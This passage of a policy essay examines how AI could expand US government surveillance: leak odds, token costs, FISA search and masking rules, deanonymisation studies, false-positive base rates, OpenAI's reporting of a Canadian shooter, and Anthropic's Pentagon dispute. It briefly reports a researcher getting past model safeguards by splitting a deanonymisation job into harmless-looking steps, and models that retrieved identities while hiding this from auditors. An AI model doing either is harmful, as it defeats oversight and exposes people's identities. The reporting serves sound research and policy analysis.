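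The figure of 0.1% is invented. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate *p* from real scandals. He assumed that by the time each one came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least half. For the NSA's surveillance he took all 30,000 employees as insiders and six years as the duration, which gave a *p* of at least 4.09 in a million per year. His highest estimate, 2.45 in 10,000, came from a scandal over the FBI's forensic laboratory. Putting his estimates into the simple formula gives these yearly chances of disclosure:

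| Yearly chance per insider | 1,000 insiders | 20 insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (invented) | 63% | 2% |
| 0.0245% (Grimes's highest) | 22% | 0.5% |
| 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest) | 0.4% | 0.008% |

Grimes deliberately chose large staff numbers to get a cautious estimate. If only 1,000 NSA employees had known about the surveillance, his method would give a *p* thirty times higher. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used three very different cases, all of which had come to light. Successfully kept secrets could not enter the sample, which makes *p* look higher than it is.

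Insiders' decisions about whether to disclose are also correlated, because insiders pass the same vetting, work in the same culture and see what happens to colleagues who talk. If 1,000 agents had known about COINTELPRO and each had independently had a 0.1% chance of exposing it every year, the chance of it staying secret for fifteen years would have been about one in three million. One disclosure can prompt another, as when O'Brien wrote his letter after seeing the documentary.

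Grimes also assumed that one leak is enough to expose a programme, but the Army's general counsel came close to explaining Pyle's article away. If the public believes a story only when a second insider confirms it, small programmes become much harder to expose. With *p* at 0.1%, the yearly chance of at least two disclosures is about 26% for 1,000 insiders and 0.02% for 20. Requiring a second source makes exposure less than half as likely for the large programme and about one-hundredth as likely for the small one.

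### A programme with few people

The Army needed agents to attend meetings and clerks to handle their reports. Pyle and a colleague interviewed 125 of these agents. If AI did most of the reading and sorting, a few analysts and engineers could run a similar programme. Its leaders could choose them for loyalty and use the same software to watch them for signs of leaking, so both *n* and *p* would fall.

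Some other people would still have to know about the programme, because somebody has to connect the data, maintain the machines and supply the model. Klein and Snowden both held technical jobs of this kind. A systems administrator on a small team might also see more of the programme than any of the Army's clerks could. But a government could give much of the technical work to cleared staff who know only their own part. Whether the model itself might refuse or report is a separate question.

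A state that automates its monitoring therefore loses a safeguard that nobody designed, and it could compensate by telling more people whose job is to report abuses. An inspector who looks for abuses and can't be fired should have a much higher *p* than an employee who risks prison. If five inspectors each had a one in three chance of finding and reporting a serious abuse within a year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 87%. These numbers are also invented and again assume independence. If all five relied on the same false account from the agency, as the British judges did with MI5, the chance that any of them would find the abuse could be close to zero.

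## What changes when an AI does the reading

Until recently, an agency that wanted to read everyone's messages would have needed enough staff to do it. No law imposed this limit, but it protected nearly everyone, because an agency could read only a small share of its data and had to choose whose messages were worth the time.

The Stasi, communist East Germany's secret police, came closer than most to overcoming that limit. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and 180,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million. That was one officer for every 180 inhabitants, or one officer or informer for every 60. At the same ratios, the United States would need 1.8 million officers and 3.6 million informers. Stasi staff also ran prisons, checked passports and spied abroad, so software could have replaced only some of them.

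In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their AI on its classified networks, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. The agreements cover "lawful operational use", so what the models may read depends largely on rules that officials wrote to govern human readers.

### The price of reading everything

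AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. Suppose a government gave a model 10,000 tokens a day, or about 7,500 words, on each of 330 million people. The text might include their emails, purchases and the places they had been. Over a year, the model would read 330 million × 10,000 × 365, or about 1.2 quadrillion tokens. At an illustrative price of $0.10 per million tokens, the reading would cost about $120 million.

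Real prices are not much higher. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, then the cheapest version of its model, by roughly 80%.

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | $0.10 | $120 million |
| GPT-5.6 Luna after the cut | $0.20 | $241 million |
| GPT-5.6 Luna before the cut | about $1 | $1.2 billion |
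| GPT-5.6 Terra, the mid-range version | $2 | $2.4 billion |

Companies charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads. A 200-token note on every person every day would add about $29 million to Luna's bill. A human reading 250 words a minute would need half an hour for each person's daily text, so the same job would take more than 20 million people working eight hours a day, every day of the year.

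The calculation assumes that the government already has the text, which it doesn't for most Americans. It also leaves out the cost of storage, secure computers, converting speech and video into text, and staff to check the results. A model that read each day separately would miss plans that unfold over weeks. Rereading everyone's past month every day would raise Luna's bill to about $7 billion, though the model could keep a running summary instead. Even so, the original $241 million is only about 0.3% of the $81.9 billion requested for the National Intelligence Program for 2026.

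In *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?* (Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of views from Stanford University, Curt Langlotz recalls that a decade ago analysts could sift only a tiny fraction of the intelligence that agencies gathered. He asks whether the same rules should apply now that AI can do the work of thousands of analysts. Amy Zegart, whose earlier work found congressional oversight of intelligence weak, calls talk of mass surveillance by the Pentagon misleading. She argues that its intelligence work targets foreigners and that law, procedural safeguards and oversight constrain it. Her argument depends on those safeguards working, and Just Security argued in July 2026 that language models weaken several of them.

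With AI, the NSA could pick many more foreigners to monitor under Section 702, and each new target would bring in more messages from Americans. Since the NSA refuses to estimate how many of those messages it holds, the public might never learn of the increase.

### Keeping data longer

Agencies can keep Americans' information past the five-year limit if a senior official justifies it in writing. Suppose a million emails are about to reach the limit. An analyst who needed ten minutes to write a justification for each one would take about a hundred working years, while a model could write them all in days.

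The official's signature might still slow the process. At one minute per email, a million decisions would take about ten working years. However, an official who trusted the model could approve its reasons almost without reading them. Just Security raises the concern that a flood of justifications would weaken the sign-off in this way. Analysts may also mark more material as potentially useful, because a model might later find a connection in it that they cannot see. The pharmacist's email about the delivery could stay in the database for that reason, even if nobody can say how it relates to foreign intelligence.

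A model could equally well help an agency delete data sooner, by reading each message shortly after collection and discarding the irrelevant ones instead of storing them for five years. The rules permit this but give agencies little reason to do it.

### Recovering a masked name

Masking hides an American's name in an intelligence report but leaves other details in. Several reports together might reveal that "a named U.S. person" is a pharmacist, lives in Ohio and has a cousin at a shipping firm in Izmir. A model that read them all might identify her, and there would be no unmasking request for anyone to check.

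Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested this ability on interviews about AI that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. In 24 of them, scientists discussed work they had published. Li had a model search the web for that work, and judged that it had found the right publications for six. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some of the publications were theses with a single author, which identified the scientist. Li got past the model's safeguards by dividing the job into harmless-looking steps.

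*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a description of each person based on their posts. For $1 to $4 per person, the agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. These people had not been hiding their identities, so they were easier to find than most anonymous users.

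The researchers also measured how the system performs as the number of accounts grows. It started from a person's LinkedIn profile and looked for the same person's forum account. When they set it so that 90% of its answers were correct, it found 68% of the people in a pool of 1,000 accounts and 55% in a pool of 89,000. If the trend continued, it would find about 27% in a pool of 100 million. Everyone in the test had an account in the pool, and a search for people who might not have one there would produce more false matches.

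A model may also identify someone when nobody has asked it to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of records without names and a second set with overlapping details. When asked only for an ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 still identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases. An intelligence analyst using such a model could therefore unmask an American without meaning to.

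Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested whether masking and instructions would prevent this. They generated 822 artificial interviews from public details about real people, so they knew who each interview was about. They tested the protective measures on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had already identified. After standard software had masked names, places and organisations, at least one of twelve model set-ups still identified the subject in 85.3% of these interviews. The remaining clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a description of a job together with a project and its dates.

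Telling the models not to identify anyone worked better, and cut their average success rate from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had come across the right name in its searches. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave the right name under this instruction, yet it had retrieved the subject's name for 62% of the interviews. Nearly all the answers in which it withheld a name still described the identifying evidence. An auditor who checked its answers only for correct names would think the instruction had worked perfectly. Cutting off the internet would not fully solve the problem either, because three models identified between 15% and 28% of all 822 people from what they had learned in training.

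None of these experiments used intelligence reports, and the people studied had left plenty of traces online. The pharmacist may have left very few. But an agency's model could search both the web and the agency's own databases, which contain her emails.

### Searching without a name

FISA defines a query as the use of one or more "terms" to retrieve communications, and since 2018 it has required a record of each term about an American. This works well when an analyst has to type a term to find someone.

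Suppose an FBI analyst suspects that the firm in Izmir is smuggling weapons parts. By the old method, she might search for the pharmacist's email address, which would require a written reason and approval from a supervisor or lawyer. With a model, she could ask who outside Turkey might be helping the firm arrange deliveries. The model might write twenty searches, including "before the holiday" and "don't ring", read 600 messages, compare them with payments and flights, and return four names, with the pharmacist's second on the list.

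| | Analyst types the pharmacist's address | Analyst asks the model a question |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the log | Her email address | The question, and perhaps the model's own searches |
| Marked as a search for an American | Yes | No |
| Written reason | Why searching for her should produce foreign intelligence | None about her |
| Record of what came back | Her messages | Four names, but perhaps not the 600 messages |
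| What an auditor would check | Whether the reason was good enough | Probably nothing, since no American appears in the log |

The right-hand column is a guess at a minimal log, because agencies have not published what their logs record when a model searches. If the analyst then looked up the pharmacist by name, the usual rules would apply, but the model's answer would already have given the analyst a reason for the search.

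The government could argue that the model used no term about an American. The FISA Court might disagree, since it reportedly decided in March 2026 that using certain filters counts as searching for Americans. But if every message that a model reads counted as a search for the people in it, the agency would have to write millions of reasons a day. A more workable rule might apply when the model picks out a particular American, whether or not anyone typed the name. Wen and Li's results suggest that an auditor enforcing that rule would need to know what the model retrieved as well as what it told the analyst.

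### Data the government buys

Phone apps and online ads collect people's locations, browsing and purchases, and brokers sell the records. Government agencies argue that the Supreme Court's protection of location records does not apply when they buy the records.

Just Security cites press reports about the Pentagon's purchases. In 2020, Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have also reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day.

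The FBI buys such data too. *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash* (Uren, 2026) describes a hearing in March 2026 at which senators asked the FBI's director, Kash Patel, about location data. Patel confirmed that the bureau buys commercial data that can be used to track Americans. He said it had produced "valuable intelligence" and, according to TechSpot, did not promise to stop. The Washington Times (2026) reported that his answer reversed what his predecessor, Christopher Wray, had told Congress in 2023. Ron Wyden called the purchases a violation of the Fourth Amendment, while the Republican senator Tom Cotton defended them.

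Four months earlier, the FBI had told PCLOB's staff that it did not buy continuous or real-time location data. Both statements could be true if the FBI buys older or patchier records. Even patchy records can be revealing if a model can combine them with other data.

Older software mostly joined records that had an identifier in common, such as a name or telephone number. A language model can join records by what they describe. Suppose an unsigned message mentions a Saturday shift at a pharmacy and a sick dog. The government has also bought location records that show a phone at a pharmacy in Ohio all day on Saturdays and at a vet's office on Tuesday. The message and the location records share no identifier, but a model could flag them as possibly belonging to the same person.

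An official could also start with a characteristic, such as a political view, and ask an AI to find everyone who has it. Studies cited by Just Security found that models can infer people's politics from text that never mentions politics.

Intelligence agencies have had a framework for commercial data since 2024. It calls for extra protection of "sensitive" data, such as limits on access and written approval, but does not say that location data is sensitive. Each agency decides which data is sensitive, partly by asking whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information, and chooses which protections to use. In 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate did not take up the bill.

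### Explaining an answer

Under intelligence directives, an analyst who reports that the pharmacist may be helping smugglers must cite sources that a reader can find and check. Language models make this harder because they generate text from patterns in an enormous body of training material, and nobody can reliably trace each statement to a source. The same model may also give inconsistent results, ranking the pharmacist second one day and omitting her the next.

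One partial remedy is to give the model a fixed set of documents and make it cite them. A reader could then confirm that the pharmacist's email exists and contains the words in the report. The citation would not explain why the model took "Uncle" to be a smuggler rather than a relative. The analyst could ask the model, but its explanation might not match how it reached its answer. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

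Agencies often answer such worries by saying that a human makes the decision. How much this helps depends on the human's time and incentives. An analyst with 300 flagged people to review in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. She may also expect more blame for dismissing someone who later attacks than for passing on a harmless name. Just Security notes that people tend to trust automated answers too much, and cites a study in which five language models overestimated their own chances of being right by 20% to 60%. A tired analyst could easily defer to a confident answer from the model. The pharmacist might then be put on a watchlist that she can hardly challenge, or get a visit from the FBI.

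### What a machine could do better

Human readers are also hard to audit. An analyst who reads a report and guesses whom it describes leaves no record of doing so, but a model's operators can record each search it runs, document it opens and answer it gives. Wen and Li could count how often the models found a name and did not disclose it only because they had such records.

Software can also apply a rule more consistently than people do. FBI agents sometimes enter an American's details as a foreigner's, or skip a step when they are busy. A program could run the same nationality check on every search. A flaw in the check would affect every search, but an auditor who found it could correct it everywhere at once.

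An agency can also test a model before giving it access to real data. It could make up 10,000 messages, some of them from Americans, and count how often the model reveals a name it should have masked. It could repeat the test after every update. No agency could test its analysts on 10,000 messages each time the rules changed.

Such tests work when somebody knows the right answer, as with masking, but much less well for predictions. Just Security points out that if a model flags a man who never attacks anyone, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something changed his mind.

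Agencies also have to carry out the tests and let outsiders see the results. Matthew Guariglia told Congress that the Pentagon was deploying AI without the rigorous trials that earlier administrations had required (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, 2026). He also warned that government secrecy and trade secrets together keep auditors from seeing how the models work. Just Security calls on Congress to make agencies disclose how their models perform and show that the rules on retention, masking and searches still work when a model does the reading.

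### Rules that an administration can withdraw

Some of the rules are laws that only Congress can repeal. Others are executive policies that a president or an agency head can drop, sometimes without telling anyone.

| Rule | Source | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Record of each search term about an American under Section 702 | 2018 law | Congress |
| Written reason and approval for the FBI's searches for Americans under Section 702 | 2024 law | Congress |
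| Five-year limit on keeping messages | 2014 law, with exceptions that agency heads can use | Congress |
| Detailed minimisation rules under Section 702 | Attorney General's procedures | Attorney General, with the FISA Court's approval |
| Detailed search and masking rules under Executive Order 12333 | Executive procedures | The administration |
| Extra protection for sensitive commercial data | 2024 intelligence framework | The administration |
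| Banned and high-risk uses of AI in national security | 2024 memorandum and framework | The administration, which withdrew them in June 2026 |

The laws in the table predate the use of language models on this scale, and none of them deals with a model that searches by meaning. The rules that did deal with AI were a memorandum on AI in national security, which President Biden issued in October 2024, and a more detailed framework issued with it. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the framework prohibited some uses of AI, such as profiling or tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. It also listed "high-impact" uses that needed more scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk.

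Just Security says the framework left agencies too much discretion and relied almost entirely on them to oversee themselves. The framework also did not address how models undermine the older rules on retention, masking and searches.

President Trump rescinded both documents on 5 June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called Biden's memorandum outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". This adds little, because unlawful surveillance was already prohibited, and it leaves open whether agencies can lawfully buy location data or ask a model about protesters. The memorandum holds agency heads responsible for protecting the privacy of "American citizens", but EPIC objects that privacy protections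 also cover noncitizens who count as US persons, such as permanent residents.

The new memorandum gave officials 90 days to write a policy on governing AI in national security systems and 120 days to submit standard methods for testing the AI. The policy and testing methods could restore some of what Trump withdrew, but they would also be executive rules. The memorandum also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

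The NSA's past policy of not buying Americans' location data is not secure either. At his 2026 confirmation hearing to lead the agency, General Joshua Rudd would not commit to keeping it, according to *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance* (Wyden, 2026). Wyden added that Rudd would not rule out secretly breaking the NSA's public policies.

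## Can AI find rare threats without flagging masses of innocent people?

Even if an agency can afford to have a model read everyone's messages, the model still has to pick out the right people. Its accuracy matters for democratic control as well as for security. Officials may start looking into the lives of harmless people the model flags, known as false positives. If false positives come in faster than officials can check them, human review becomes a formality.

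### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 3,000 of the 330 million people in the United States are planning an attack, and a detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would find 2,970 plotters, but it would also flag about 330,000 harmless people, so fewer than one in a hundred people flagged would be a plotter.

The reason is the base rate, which is the share of the population that really is what the detector looks for. Here it is 1 in 110,000. Call the base rate *p*, the share of plotters that the detector catches *s*, and the share of harmless people it wrongly flags *f*. The share of alarms that are right is then:

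*ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Raising *s* from 99% to 100% would find 30 more plotters, but 330,000 people would still be wrongly flagged. The share of alarms that are right depends far more on *f* than on *s*. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only 2,970 people, or about 1 in 111,000. If there were 300 plotters instead of 3,000, the limit would be about 1 in 1.1 million.

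A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the table, the second detector is assumed to be as accurate as the first and to check only the people the first one flagged.

| Checks | Plotters flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 2,970 | 330,000 | 0.9% |
| Two detectors with independent mistakes | 2,940 | 330 | 90% |
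| Two detectors, where half of the first one's mistakes also fool the second | 2,940 | 165,000 | 1.7% |

Independent checks are hard to achieve. If one model mistakes the pharmacist's email about a delivery before the holiday for a coded message, another model that learned from similar text will probably misread it too. An analyst who sees the first model's explanation before reading the email may make the same mistake. A check against different evidence, such as a record of what the cousin shipped, would be much more useful, but the agency may have no such evidence for most people.

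Spending 40 hours on each of the 333,000 alarms would occupy about 6,700 agents for a year, roughly half the number of special agents at the FBI. If agents needed a judge's permission before looking further, the courts would face more than 900 applications a day, while the FISA Court issued 278 individual orders in all of 2025. Officials would have to approve most alarms without much thought or ignore most of them, and ignoring most of them would mean missing most of the plotters.

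The 0.1% figure also means little without a time period. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of people each day, and its errors were independent from day to day, it would flag about 31% of the population at least once in a year. A real detector would probably keep flagging many of the same people, so the total would be lower, but those people would come under suspicion repeatedly.

Someone who agrees with Bostrom that a single attacker might one day kill billions could accept all these mistakes for the sake of safety. But somebody would still have to find the 2,970 plotters among the 333,000 people flagged.

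### Starting from a lead

The same detector's alarms are far more likely to be right when it searches a smaller and more suspicious group. Suppose an agency runs it on 10,000 people who have been in touch with known terrorist recruiters, and 100 of them are plotters. It would flag 99 plotters and about 10 harmless people, so 91% of its alarms would be right. This higher share of correct alarms is the main statistical difference between targeted monitoring and a search of the whole population. But a targeted search misses a plotter who has never contacted anyone the agency knows about.

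Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that terrorist attacks are too rare and too different from one another to give software a reliable pattern. Card companies can learn what fraud looks like because they see a great deal of it, and a mistake usually means only a phone call to a customer. Jonas and Harper thought investigators would do better to follow leads. The government already knew of two of the September 11 hijackers, who had lived in San Diego under their own names, and ordinary records connected them to others in the plot.

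The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reached a similar conclusion in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). Its committee thought identifying terrorists automatically through data mining was neither feasible nor desirable as a research goal. It saw more promise in software that helps analysts investigate people they already have reason to suspect.

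Language models weaken part of this argument. A model can recognise a plan that somebody describes without needing hundreds of examples of past attacks, and it might recognise a plot unlike any before it. But plotters are as rare as they were in 2006, and a careful plotter's messages may look much like the pharmacist's.

### What mass monitoring has found

The NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records is the best-documented test of whether such monitoring stops attacks. Analysts could start with a suspicious number and trace its contacts three steps out. If each number had 50 contacts and none overlapped, the third step alone would add 125,000 numbers. From 2012, the FISA Court let the NSA run these searches automatically and keep the results in a separate store, which analysts could search without showing suspicion again.

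In *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), PCLOB's chairman presented the board's findings on the programme to Congress. The board had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

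The records gave investigators more leads on known suspects, although these mostly duplicated what the FBI had found itself. The records also helped show that some foreign plots had no American connection, which let agencies spend their time elsewhere. The board doubted that this second benefit could justify collecting everybody's phone records. Until the programme ended, it wanted analysts to stop after two steps instead of three, which in the example would cut the outermost group from 125,000 numbers to 2,500.

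The narrower system that replaced it in 2015 did little better. PCLOB found that it cost more than $100 million over three years and that errors in the data kept coming back after the NSA tried to fix them. *The New York Times* reported in 2020 that the system had produced only two unique leads.

In January 2014 the New America Foundation, a Washington research group, said that claims about how many threats NSA surveillance had averted were overblown. President Obama, for example, had put the number at "at least 50". The group had examined the cases of 225 people linked to al-Qaeda or inspired by it. Most of the investigations began with informants, tips from local communities or targeted intelligence work, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA snooping didn't make America much safer, report says*. The phone records helped start at most 1.8% of the cases, or about four, and Section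 702 helped start 4.4%, or about ten.

In *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*, Wittes (2014) argued that New America had counted the wrong cases. Nearly all involved Americans or US residents, whereas the NSA mainly watches foreigners abroad. They were also mostly prosecutions, and a plot broken up overseas may never reach an American court. When the NSA supplies a tip, prosecutors usually present evidence that the FBI gathered afterwards, so the tip may never become public. New America also counted only how an investigation began, although intelligence can matter at any stage. After a bombing, for example, the FBI would want to know whether the bombers had accomplices abroad.

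These are good objections to New America's figure for Section 702. In July 2014, PCLOB reported on more than 50 terrorism cases in which Section 702 had helped. About 40 took place entirely abroad, so New America would have missed most of those. In about 30 of the 50-plus cases, Section 702 gave the first sign of an unknown plot or terrorist. But Wittes's objections are a much weaker defense of the phone records program. The NSA collected those records largely to find people inside the United States, and PCLOB had looked for contributions at every stage in files that New America could not see.

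The board still considered Section 702 valuable in 2023, though it was much less sure of the value of searches for Americans. The Brennan Center quotes the board's finding that the government could not identify "a single criminal prosecution arising from U.S. person queries". Wittes's point about prosecutions applies here too, since a search can help stop an attack without producing evidence for a trial. Klein's example from 2024, in which the FBI found a suspect who had already chosen targets, suggests this sometimes happens.

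Section 702 probably produced more than the phone records partly because it starts with chosen foreigners and collects what they write.

British experience is more favourable to bulk records. MI5 has used them against live attack plans and to investigate people travelling to Syria. It made 20,042 applications to search them in 2015, whereas the NSA searched its phone records for only about 300 numbers in 2012. But an investigator who already has a suspect can get useful answers from a large database without software that picks out suspects. Britain's results are therefore better evidence for keeping bulk records than for letting a model decide who looks dangerous.

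### Why predictions are hard to check

An agency cannot reliably learn from a model's apparent mistakes. If a person the model flagged never attacks anyone, the agency cannot tell whether the alarm was wrong. Just Security points out that if the model passes over someone who later carries out an attack, it may have missed a warning sign, or there may have been none to find.

No agency could therefore measure the 99% in the example directly. It would need a complete list of plotters, including those who lost interest before anyone noticed them. Staff could write imaginary plots and count how many the model catches, but real plotters may write less clearly than staff imagine, or avoid writing anything down.

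Researchers can check predictions of violence much better when violence is common and they can follow people for years. In a 2012 review in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, Seena Fazel and colleagues checked such predictions for nearly 25,000 people, mainly offenders and psychiatric patients, about a quarter of whom went on to offend. Of those whom standard assessments had rated a moderate or high risk of violence, about 41% later committed a violent offence. So more than half of these warnings were wrong, even in groups where violence was fairly common.

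Language models may outperform those assessments, which mostly relied on checklists. But no intelligence agency has published an error rate for a model used to find attackers, and a good score on a few hundred invented threats would be weak evidence about *f*. A model could correctly classify all 500 harmless messages in a test and still wrongly flag hundreds of thousands of Americans.

An agency could roughly estimate *f*, without settling any individual case, by running the model on a random sample of 100,000 people. A sample that size should contain only about one plotter, so if the model flagged 100 people, nearly all the alarms would have to be wrong. This test could expose a bad detector but could not show that a detector was good enough. At a false positive rate of 1 in 111,000, false alarms would be about as rare as plotters, and the testers would again have to work out which alarms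 were false. They would also have to read 100,000 people's messages to run the test.

### When an AI company reports its users

AI companies already use software to look for dangerous users. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother, then five children and a teacher at a local school, according to the German broadcaster DW. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June and had not told the police.

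O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to the Canadian government why the company had not told the police. An automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who decided that it broke the company's usage rules. But they did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required before it told the police. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, write that the software had flagged the user's conversations several times, and that employees had debated whether to alert the police before the company's leaders decided against it.

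The software had therefore flagged a future killer, and people had reviewed her case. The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either, because she used a second account that OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

Two weeks after the shooting, Canadian ministers told OpenAI to improve its safety procedures quickly or face legislation (Reuters, *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures*, 2026). O'Leary replied that the company had loosened its criteria for contacting the police some months earlier, so a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of how sensitive its software is.

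Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said that OpenAI would also review cases it had already flagged and report any that met the new standard. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

With hindsight, OpenAI should have called the police. It is harder to say what rule it should follow, because O'Leary did not give the number of other people whom the company had banned after similar conversations and who never hurt anyone. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 100 of whom will try to kill several people this year. These figures are invented, but they show what a looser rule can cost:

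| Rule for telling the police | Attackers reported | Harmless users reported |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: wrongly reports 1 in 100,000 users | 50 | 10,000 |
| Loose: wrongly reports 1 in 20,000 users | 80 | 50,000 |

The looser rule leads to reports on 30 more attackers and 40,000 more harmless people, or about 1,300 harmless people for each extra attacker. Many people would accept that if the police only made a tactful phone call, but they might object if officers searched the homes of harmless people such as novelists and unhappy teenagers.

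A mistaken report can do lasting damage. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* that a San Francisco father had photographed his small son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture as child abuse, and the police obtained a warrant for the contents of his account. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

After a case like Tumbler Ridge, a company has good reason to report too many people, because the public hears about the attacker the company missed but seldom about the harmless users it reported. Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, could add to this pressure by requiring chatbot companies to tell a new Digital Safety Commission what criteria, if any, they use for reporting users who may kill or seriously injure someone. An opinion article in The Epoch Times, *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access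 to information at risk*, argues that companies will take this as encouragement to hand over private conversations that the police would otherwise need a judge's permission to see.

Disclosing the criteria would at least let an outside body judge them. To learn how often they pick out harmless people, the commission would also need to know how many users each company reported and what the police found. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia's government wanted a stronger law. In September the province also asked for a change to the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable.

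As of 5 December 2026, the bill was still before a committee of the House of Commons, and MediaPolicy.ca expected it to change (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). Until a law passes, OpenAI largely decides for itself when to report a Canadian user. The company is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents related to the shooting, according to The Canadian Press (*OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

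## Can the AI company or the model refuse?

An AI company has to decide whether to tell the state when it finds a dangerous user and, if the state is its customer, whether its model should do the monitoring. Anthropic refused part of that monitoring work in February 2026, and the lawsuits that followed revealed much of its negotiation with the Pentagon.

### The limits in Anthropic's contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave military customers looser terms than the public, allowing them to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The terms still prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon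 attacks without a human making the decision.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce these limits by technical means or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Claude Gov, the government version, recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the scoring could not block anything. The company would have learned of a breach only if somebody told it.

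In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to officials that AI made surveillance possible on a scale that existing law "was not written to address". Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In experiments by Ko and colleagues, models identified people without being asked, which gives some support to that worry.

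The Pentagon had practical objections. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. A commander could reasonably dislike having to do that in the middle of an operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that press reports linked this complaint to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use of Claude in that operation.

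On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's wording. Otherwise he would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

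### Two courts, two statutes

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued an injunction that suspended the measures. On 27 August she gave Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on almost all its claims.

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process by punishing it without warning or a chance to respond. The law behind this designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and Lin held that Anthropic was not one. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. A deployed model does not change, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

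Lin's ruling protects a company from retaliation for publicly refusing to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans, but it does not prevent anyone from doing that work. Lin did not decide whether such use would be lawful, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

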